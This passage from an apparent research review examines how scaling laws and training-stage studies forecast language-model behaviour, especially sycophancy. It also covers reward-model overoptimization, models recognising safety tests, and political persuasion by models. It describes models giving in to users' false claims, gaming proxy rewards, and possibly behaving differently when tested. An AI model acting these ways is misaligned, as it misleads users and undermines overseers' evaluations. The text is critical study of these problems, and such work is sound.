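This result does not necessarily contradict Perez and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Many of the questions in the 2022 study were about matters of opinion, where no established fact contradicts the user's view. On factual questions, larger models are more likely to have learned the answer well. They could therefore change fewer answers even if a user's opinion influenced them as much as it influenced smaller models.

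De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated these two influences in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion weights. They gave each model a choice between a true answer *a* and a false one *b*, and defined its margin for the truth as

*S* = log P(*a*) − log P(*b*).

Let *S*₀ be the margin without pressure, and let the push be the amount by which pressure lowers it. The model changes its answer when the push exceeds *S*₀. For example, a model that gives the true answer a probability of 70% has a margin of 0.85, so a push of 1.5 changes its answer. A model that starts at 95% has a margin of 2.94, so it keeps the true answer under a push of 2, even though pressure lowered its margin more.

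As base models increased in size, their margins grew, but they also became slightly more sensitive to pressure. In post-trained models, margins grew faster with size and sensitivity fell. Post-training often made small models easier to sway but usually made large ones harder to sway. A single figure for how often models change their answers would not show these differences.

Models changed their answers 17% of the time when a very unsure user suggested the false answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when the claim came from an expert. De Marez and colleagues note that earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether larger models are easier to sway. One found that smaller models follow misleading users more often, while another found that larger Llama 2 chat models were more easily influenced by explanations attached to the wrong answer.

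Studies of other forms of sycophancy still disagree about the effect of model size. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy in small models that score images, but its significance figure implies a sample of only six models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable personas to 13 models and found no clear relationship between size and how much the persona affected sycophancy. In *SyPS* (2026), a model with 70 billion weights was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion weights differed widely.

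### Four or five points on a line

With four or five sizes from one family, a researcher can establish whether a disposition increases or decreases with size over the range tested, but some apparent trends will be due to chance. If scores differ only by chance, the scores of four models have 24 equally likely orders, one of which rises at every step. Of 150 dispositions measured in four sizes, about six would therefore rise steadily by chance on average, compared with between one and two in five sizes.

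Each model size usually comes from a single training run, and another seed might have put the models in a different order. Asking more questions measures each model more precisely but does not remove this uncertainty. Agreement between separately trained families is better evidence, as when GPT-Neo/J showed a trend similar to GPT-3's on misconceptions.

Even a real trend may not continue beyond the largest model tested. The trend on misconceptions appeared in several model families and had a plausible explanation in the training objective, but it reversed in later models. A formula fitted to existing results gives a more exact prediction for the next size, but it can miss a reversal that those results don't show.

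If developers change only the number of weights, the comparison is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it shows that size makes a difference under that training regime, but not what difference it would make under another. De Marez and colleagues found that sensitivity to pressure rose slightly with size in base models and fell with size in post-trained ones, so a general claim about size and sycophancy has to specify the post-training. Outsiders can rarely tell from released models which part of the post-training matters, because developers usually publish each size with only one version of the later stages.

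## Fitting curves and making forecasts

Researchers can use a trend across model sizes to predict that the next model will probably do better or worse, but not by how much. To predict the amount, they need a scaling law, which is a formula whose constants are adjusted to match existing training runs. A common choice is a power law, in which making a model ten times larger always multiplies the result by the same factor. The fitted curve only summarizes past runs unless researchers also state the range of models it covers and test it on a model they left out of the fit, preferably a larger one.

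### A formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law predicts pretraining loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

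DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the second term is 0.052, the third is 0.251, and the predicted loss is 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from too little training, which suggests that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same amount of computation. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.94. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token would rise from 13.6% to 14.4%.

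Hoffmann and colleagues had arrived at similar recommendations using two other methods, so they trained this smaller model and called it Chinchilla. It had more than four times as many weights as the largest model in the fit, and it predicted text better than Gopher on every collection they tried. However, some of the test passages may have been in its larger training set. The experiment also compared only two large runs, and it tested which model would be better, not whether the loss would be 1.94.

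The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the third term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The new constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but the gap is less than half what the old constants gave. The old constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

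The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on the C4 web text and got an *E* of about 1.87 and 0.35 for both exponents, which it had required to be equal. But when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on C4 and on computer code, they again found that weights and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. This rule for dividing compute applied to new data better than the exact constants did.

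A close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the full set of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well, but it predicts less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted and held-out runs grows. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas by R², the share of the variation in results that a formula explains. Two variants of one formula had R² values of 0.995 and 0.996, yet on the most distant runs the second variant's error was almost four times the first's.

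Researchers also can't tell much about a model's behavior from its loss. Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions correctly, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. But the text the two models wrote without a prompt was about equally toxic, with average scores of 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. To forecast a behavior, researchers have to measure that behavior and fit a curve to the results.

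### Optimizing a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted curves to a side effect of preference training. A reward model only approximates what raters want, so beyond some point, answers it scores higher are worse. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a fine-tuned GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

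They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting point. One method, best-of-*n* sampling, generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gain in gold score was

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

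Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks as optimization continues. Both constants are unrelated to those in the loss formula.

For best-of-*n* sampling, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, with a gain of 1. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises *d* to 3.16 and cuts the gain to 0.66, even though the chosen answers have higher proxy scores.

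Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying various forms on their data. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on 60,000, so they were predicting results they had not yet seen. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could also predict the highest gold score for different proxy sizes. A larger GPT-3 model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same *d*.

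*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgments, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

These formulas describe the gap between a proxy and the judge it imitates. They don't cover faults in the judge, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model that becomes more sycophantic could get a higher gold score, and the curve would show this as an improvement. To forecast sycophancy, researchers would have to measure it separately at each value of *d*.

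### Recognizing tests

A model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this ability follows a power law in model size, based on 15 models from four families with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. For each layer of a model, they used 203 example prompts to find the direction in its internal activity that best separated tests from ordinary use. They then checked how well this direction separated the two kinds of prompt in a set of 400 others. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability of ranking a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Each model's result was the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the model's best layer.

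The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent, no R² and no forecast for a model left out of the fit. It lists only ten models in the four families, and only one family has more than two sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because they suspected these models had been trained on test data. Choosing the best layer may also favor larger models, since they usually have more layers to choose from. Because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5, a rising power law can't hold at every size.

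Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used a similar method on 11 models and found no general rise with model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the AUROC went from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion weights, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59. In two checks, Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, so their Gemma result could still be correct, but the trend clearly doesn't hold for every family.

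The internal signal also differed from what the models said. The smallest Llama 3.2 model had the strongest internal signal of all 11 models but did no better than chance when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test. Even a perfect forecast of the internal signal would not show that a model uses the signal, let alone uses it to deceive. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless claim that their law can be used to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

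### Size and post-training in persuasion

Studies of political persuasion use far more data. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write messages on American political issues and showed the messages to about 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the largest were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic.

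In a later study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used conversations instead of single messages. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Across all models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.59 points.

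The trend with size was reliable only when models had the same post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the open models identical post-training, and among these the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85).

A direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, shows how much post-training might matter. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. Based on the overall trend, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain by making a model larger. Hackenburg and colleagues assume that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. The share of claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage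 points lower for the newer version.

Hackenburg and colleagues also changed post-training themselves. They trained a reward model to predict how much an answer would shift someone's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations did not significantly change persuasiveness. A forecast of persuasion based on size alone could therefore be badly wrong if a developer changed the kind of post-training. It would also cover only how well models persuade people when told to, as they were in these experiments, and not whether they try to do so without being told.

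### Forecasts across model families

Outsiders can't train hundreds of models, and they often don't know how much compute a developer used. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, work around these limits by starting with the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few combined scores, or capability factors, account for nearly all the differences between models.

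In their account, the capability factors within a family rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Performance on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve,

*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + …)),

where the *S* terms are a model's capability factors and *a* and the *b* terms are constants fitted for that task. The curve is nearly flat for weak models, steep in the middle, and flat again near a perfect score. To make a forecast for a new model, researchers need only its benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones, including GPT-4's performance as an agent.

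This method works for tasks that depend mainly on general capability. Researchers could also use it to forecast a disposition such as sycophancy, which rose with capability in *Safetywashing*. But it would give the same forecast for two models with the same benchmark scores, even if one developer had rewarded agreement and the other had penalized it.

### Results without clean curves

Developers have had some success forecasting benchmark results as well as loss, as Biderman and colleagues note, but this may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance might jump, fall or follow no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also completely change the pattern. A researcher who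 publishes one smooth curve may therefore have chosen a favorable task or setup, so it would help to know how many tasks they tried.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that some sudden jumps in scores come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 50% of tokens right will get 0.1% of answers right, one that gets 80% of tokens right will get 11%, and one that gets 95% right will get 60%. Accuracy on each token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The jump may disappear if the score gives partial credit.

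Such a jump still matters to users, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. But researchers could forecast the accuracy for each token and use it to calculate the score for whole answers. This won't remove every jump, and some jumps depend on the seed of the training run.

Scoring can create the same problem for sycophancy. In the study by De Marez and colleagues, a model changes its answer when pressure from the user outweighs the margin by which it favors the true answer. If many questions have similar margins, a small, steady increase in sensitivity to pressure could make the model suddenly change its answers to all of them. Researchers would see a jump if they recorded only whether each answer changed, but recording the margins would show a gradual trend that they might be able to extrapolate.

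### Prediction and explanation

By Woodward's standard, the loss formula does more than summarize past runs. Hoffmann and colleagues set the number of weights and tokens themselves, so their runs were interventions. Developers can use the formula, within its range, to predict how the loss would change if they changed either number. The formula's form also has some theoretical basis, since its terms separate the unpredictability of text from the limits of the model and its training. But nobody derived the constants from theory. Results for simpler systems suggested exponents of about one half, well above those Hoffmann and colleagues found.

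The capability factors in observational scaling laws can predict a result, but a developer can't set them directly. Training on benchmark questions might raise a model's scores without improving its performance on the task that researchers want to forecast.

Biderman and colleagues compare scaling laws with the equations of motion, which follow from a deeper theory and are not just curves fitted to past observations. They also cite Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimeters long. He predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it must exist, and biologists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin relied on an account of how orchids reproduce and couldn't have made the prediction by fitting a curve to earlier cases. A theory of training would similarly have to predict what happens when developers add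 a stage that no earlier run included.

The curves for behavior can't yet forecast the effect of changing what the training text contains or what the raters prefer. Their variables measure only amounts, such as the number of weights, the compute, the number of ratings and the distance *d*. A scaling law for sycophancy would need a variable for how strongly the ratings favor agreeing with the user. Researchers could train models on several mixtures of ratings, fit a curve to the results, and then forecast how often a model trained on a new mixture would give in to the user.

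## Following models through pretraining

A scaling law usually takes one result from each finished model, so it can't show when in training a behavior appeared or what came before it. Researchers who want that history need checkpoints and a record of the text the model had been trained on by each checkpoint, so they mostly use open model suites rather than commercial models.

### What a suite holds fixed

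The research group EleutherAI built its Pythia models to study how models change during pretraining. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The team trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, in batches of about 2 million. They saved 154 checkpoints per model, including ten from the first 512 batches, when models change fastest. The earlier suites they reviewed had at most 30 checkpoints per model.

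Within each copy of the suite, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and a program released with them reconstructs every batch. Researchers can therefore compare models of different sizes trained on the same documents, or list everything a model was trained on between two checkpoints. The team generally used lower learning rates for larger models, so size isn't quite the only difference between them.

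After 65,000 batches, 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text. Earlier checkpoints didn't show this pattern, so testing only the finished models would not have revealed when it began. Smaller models mostly never showed it.

Olmo 3's models were trained on up to about 20 times as much text as Pythia's, and researchers can follow them through midtraining and post-training to a finished assistant. Olmo 3 is less useful for studying scale because it comes in only two sizes.

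A newer suite varies the architecture. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained transformers, the usual kind of language model, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. They used six seeds for each architecture and saved 73 checkpoints per run, 1,314 in all. For each seed, they trained all three architectures on the same passages at the same steps.

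### Single words first, then longer sequences

The best-supported pattern from these suites involves n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of these sequences. Suppose a million-word text contains "tea" 300 times, "cup" 200 times, "cup of" 150 times and "cup of tea" 60 times. A 1-gram model uses only single-word frequencies, so it always gives "tea" a probability of 0.03%. A 2-gram model also uses the previous word, so after "cup" it gives "of" a probability of 150/200, or 75%. A 3-gram model uses the previous two words, so after "cup of" it gives "tea" a probability of 60/150, or 40%.

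Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million weights each and saved 222 checkpoints per model. After 100 updates, 99.8% of the tokens the models wrote were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 updates, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". After 10,000 updates, one model continued "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life". By a million updates, the models could write several coherent sentences in a row.

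Chang and colleagues then compared the models' predictions on new text with those of n-gram models. The predictions were closest to those of a 1-gram model after about 1,000 updates, then to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. Trott explains that a model that knows nothing else about English does best at first by giving high probabilities to common words. Any particular longer sequence appears less often, so it makes sense that a model needs more text to learn it.

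The average loss falls smoothly during training, but the loss on an individual token can rise or drop suddenly. Chang and colleagues found that these jumps tended to come at similar points in all five runs, although the text was in a different order in each run. Particular documents therefore can't explain the jumps. The mix of text stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain them either. They conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. Researchers could not have drawn this conclusion from the finished models alone.

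### How much the counts explain

Michaelov and colleagues measured how much of a model's behavior is explained by three such simple statistics: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. For each checkpoint, they fitted a weighted sum of the three to the log probabilities that the model gave to about 78,000 words in sentences it had not been trained on.

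At its peak, the weighted sum explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, but this was early in training, when models predicted little more than word frequency and wrote badly. The share then fell sharply and leveled off. After the first few dozen updates (128 in the smallest model), it never dropped below half, even for the model with 12 billion weights.

Explaining half is less impressive than it sounds, because n-gram counts contain real information about English and any good predictor's probabilities should correlate with them. Michaelov and colleagues found better evidence that models rely on the counts too much. The models kept giving common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities justified. The share that the three statistics explained fell most in the largest models, late in training, when those models were also beginning to outperform smaller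 ones on benchmarks. Much of what makes large models useful is therefore probably in what those statistics don't explain.

The phases came in the same order for all three architectures, for two collections of training text, and for sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights, but their timing was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models trained on other text, the larger one reached them later. Measuring time in tokens instead of updates didn't remove the differences between suites. A law could therefore describe the order of the phases, but nobody has a formula for their timing.

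This evidence comes close to an intervention on architecture in Woodward's sense, since the text and its order stayed the same. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million weights and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may force models through these phases. That is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because every model had this objective. A stronger test would be to train the same network on the same text with a different objective.

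### Similar behavior at equal loss

Checkpoints also let researchers compare a large model partway through training with a small model that has finished. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) did this with six of Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 175 billion weights. It compared the models at equal perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

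Models of different sizes made similar predictions when they had the same perplexity. Their average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt, also followed nearly the same curve against perplexity at every size. No other measure of training gave such a close match across sizes. Smaller models did better than larger ones with equal compute, except for the very smallest, while larger models did better with equal amounts of text.

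If this holds generally, size and training time would affect behavior only through loss, so a law of behavior should use loss as its variable. For example, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 10 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens should reach the same loss as one with 1 billion weights trained on about 180 billion tokens, so the two should behave alike. Researchers could predict the loss from the training plan, then the behavior from the loss. Some trends that look like effects of size, such as the PaLM models' results, may be effects of loss.

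The claim is about averages, and Xia and colleagues report exceptions. They combined a small and a large model to generate text to which the small one assigned a higher probability than the large one did. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Early in training, the probability of this kind of text rose in the smallest model and in larger ones. It later fell in the larger models and levelled off in the smallest. A model with 1.3 billion weights also kept getting worse at predicting some tokens during training. Larger models got worse at first too, but then improved. This resembles the U-shaped curves that Wei and colleagues found across finished models of different sizes.

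A more serious limit is that all the OPT models learned from the same text. Loss measures how well a model predicts a particular mix of documents. Two models could reach the same loss after reading very different amounts of flattering dialogue, for example. Xia and colleagues warn that the relationship may be less clear between models trained on different collections. They also studied only base models, and assistants built from equally good base models can still differ in their preference training. Loss could replace size in a law of behavior, but the law would still need variables for the data and the post-training.

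### A mechanism and an ability that appear together

Researchers can also use checkpoints to connect a behavior to the parts of the network that produce it. The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Zelmira Okafor" and later repeats "Zelmira", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next, even if the name never appeared in the training text. Such heads could help with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

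In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues describe induction heads as a success for the study of training. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly early in training, just as in-context learning improves. But Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized it in their weights. The heads may therefore help explain how the ability first appears, but not how a finished model does a particular task. Sudden onset is also not the rule, since Xia and colleagues saw only steady change in everything they examined.

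Many things change at once early in training, so two changes appearing together is weak evidence that one causes the other. Trott and a colleague tested such a link by studying how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, certain attention heads began to draw information from the adjective just as the model began to tell the meanings apart. Disabling those heads made the model worse at the task, but it made no difference at checkpoints from before the ability appeared, as one would expect if the heads contributed to that ability.

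Disabling individual attention heads did less damage in larger models, because several heads did overlapping work. The heads in small models also seemed to follow simpler rules, such as attending to the previous word, and they failed when Trott and his colleague rearranged the sentences.

### Forecasting which passages a model will memorize

If a developer could tell from an early checkpoint that a model would recite private information, they could stop the run and change the data. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether memorization can be predicted this way in the Pythia models. They gave a model 32 tokens from its training text and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then measured how well smaller models, or earlier checkpoints, predicted which passages the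 finished 12-billion-weight model would memorize.

A forecast's precision is the share of flagged passages that the large model memorizes, and its recall is the share of the large model's memorized passages that were flagged. Compute figures are rough shares of the compute used by the full 12-billion-weight run, calculated from model size and amount of text.

| Predictor | Share of compute | Precision | Recall |
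|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million weights | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12-billion-weight model, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12-billion-weight model, middle checkpoint | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12-billion-weight model, late checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

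The large model memorized nearly everything that a small model memorized. But a developer who wants to protect private information needs to know what the large model won't memorize, which requires high recall. Of every 100 passages that the large model memorized, the smallest model missed about 80 and the early checkpoint missed 50. Recall rose above 90% only after 86% of the computation was done, too late to save much of it.

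An early draft of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The 2026 position paper still describes checkpoints as better predictors than smaller finished models, but the corrected numbers don't support this at equal compute. At 58% of the compute, the smaller finished model had a recall of 79.5%, compared with 71.1% for the checkpoint.

Biderman and colleagues suggested putting sensitive passages at the beginning of training so that developers could check early whether the model was memorizing them. They based this advice on the finding that a passage's position in training didn't affect whether the model memorized it, but later studies overturned that finding. If models memorize late text more readily, moving a passage to the start could make the finished model less likely to retain it. That would help protect privacy, but it would make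 the early check a worse guide to whether the model memorizes text elsewhere in the data.

The forecast failed partly because it was about individual passages. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to the average amount of memorization, but an average doesn't identify which passages are memorized. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2024) similarly note that models of a given size and architecture score fairly consistently on broad benchmarks but respond inconsistently to specific inputs. The forecast was also based only on what other models had memorized, not on the content of the passages. Accounting for repetition or standard wording might improve it, though Biderman and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026.

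### From word prediction to dispositions

Most of these findings are about how well base models predict words, and many come from models with fewer than a billion weights. The OPT evidence extends to models with 175 billion weights, but those models were trained on about a twentieth as much text as Olmo 3. These findings don't show when a model acquires a habit such as agreeing with users, or whether the habit would persist after post-training.

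In the Pythia work, Biderman and colleagues did track something closer to a disposition. They used pairs of sentences, one fitting a gender stereotype more closely than the other, and recorded how often a model assigned the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The scores fluctuated during training, and the team could not say whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

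Studies that trace personality or values through pretraining will face the same problem. An early checkpoint, like a very small model, barely understands a questionnaire and may answer "yes" because the word is common. A steady rise in "yes" answers could then reflect the model moving from one n-gram phase to the next. Researchers could check for this by giving the same questions to n-gram models built from the same text. If those models showed the same rise, there would be no reason to attribute it to a change in personality or values.

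Factual sycophancy may be easier to trace because researchers can measure it with probabilities. De Marez and colleagues' margin for the truth compares the probabilities of a true and a false answer, so the model doesn't need to hold a conversation. Researchers could measure this margin at every checkpoint, with and without a user's false claim in the prompt, to see whether a model becomes sensitive to such claims before or after it learns the facts.

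## Following one trait through post-training

Some developers release a copy of the weights after each stage of post-training. Researchers can then ask the base model and each model trained from it the same questions to see at which stage a trait appears. Several teams have done this for sycophancy, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### Sycophancy at every stage

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF had little effect on this. Yao, Parihar and colleagues review later findings in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion weights, and supervised fine-tuning on instructions increased it. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist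 tested them on some of Perez and colleagues' questions. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied Olmo 3 7B during pretraining, when it was learning to predict text. They had each checkpoint write about a sycophantic character and an opposite one, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity. Adding this difference to the activity during generation makes the text more sycophantic. The method worked after 0.22% of pretraining, and differences computed from early checkpoints still affected the finished assistant. However, a model that can represent sycophancy and write sycophantic characters may rarely be sycophantic itself.

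Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave base and post-trained models from five families seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion or a wrongly solved example. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a correct answer to the suggested one 11 times, and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. These are counts, not rates, so a base model that knew fewer answers had fewer chances to switch, but that could hardly explain a roughly 500-fold difference. Three other families showed a similar gap. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the base model switched more often than the post-trained one. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter and write some of the pretraining text, which might explain the exception, though Gupta and colleagues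 couldn't test this.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that most of the increase happens during preference training. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong. Olmo 3 7B gave up its answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO, and reinforcement learning left the rate about the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that DPO weakened the effect of adding the sycophantic direction in the same model, so DPO made Olmo 3 harder to steer toward sycophancy even though it made the model more likely to give in to an objection.

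The models tested in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) were probably chat models, although Yao and colleagues cite the results as evidence about base models. The paper reports that Gemma 3 4B dropped 40.7% of its correct answers after a polite objection, and Llama 3.2 3B dropped 51.7%. It uses "base" to mean a model without the paper's intervention, and its transcripts contain replies typical of chat assistants, such as "You are correct to question me! My apologies."

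### Gap, push and flip

Most of these studies report how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues instead separate the influence of a suggestion from the firmness of the model's original answer, much as De Marez and colleagues did with their margin for the truth. The *gap* is the log probability of the model's original answer minus that of the suggested one, and the gap without a suggestion measures firmness. The *push* is how much the gap shrinks when a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" comes before the question. A *flip* means that the suggested answer becomes the model's most probable one, which requires a push at least as large as the starting gap. With four options, even a push that large doesn't guarantee a flip, because a third option may be the most probable.

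Suppose the correct answer is C and a user suggests B. A base model gives C a probability of 50%, B 25%, A 15% and D 10%, so the gap in log-probability between C and B is log(50/25), or 0.69. A post-trained model gives C 96%, B 2%, and A and D 1% each, for a gap of 3.87. The suggestion narrows the gap by 1.5 in both models, which multiplies the odds of B against C by 4.5. If nothing else changes, the base model now gives B 60% and C 27%, so it switches to B. The post-trained model gives B 8% and C 90%, so it keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would make the post-trained model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both models equally. If the post-trained model were this confident in a wrong answer, it would also keep that answer when a user suggested the right one.

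### Claims in the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion weights, from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They count these as five lineages, but Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there are only four base models. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including TruthfulQA and the general knowledge test MMLU. For each question, the team tried 40 sentences that each named an answer option and differed in the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the claim.

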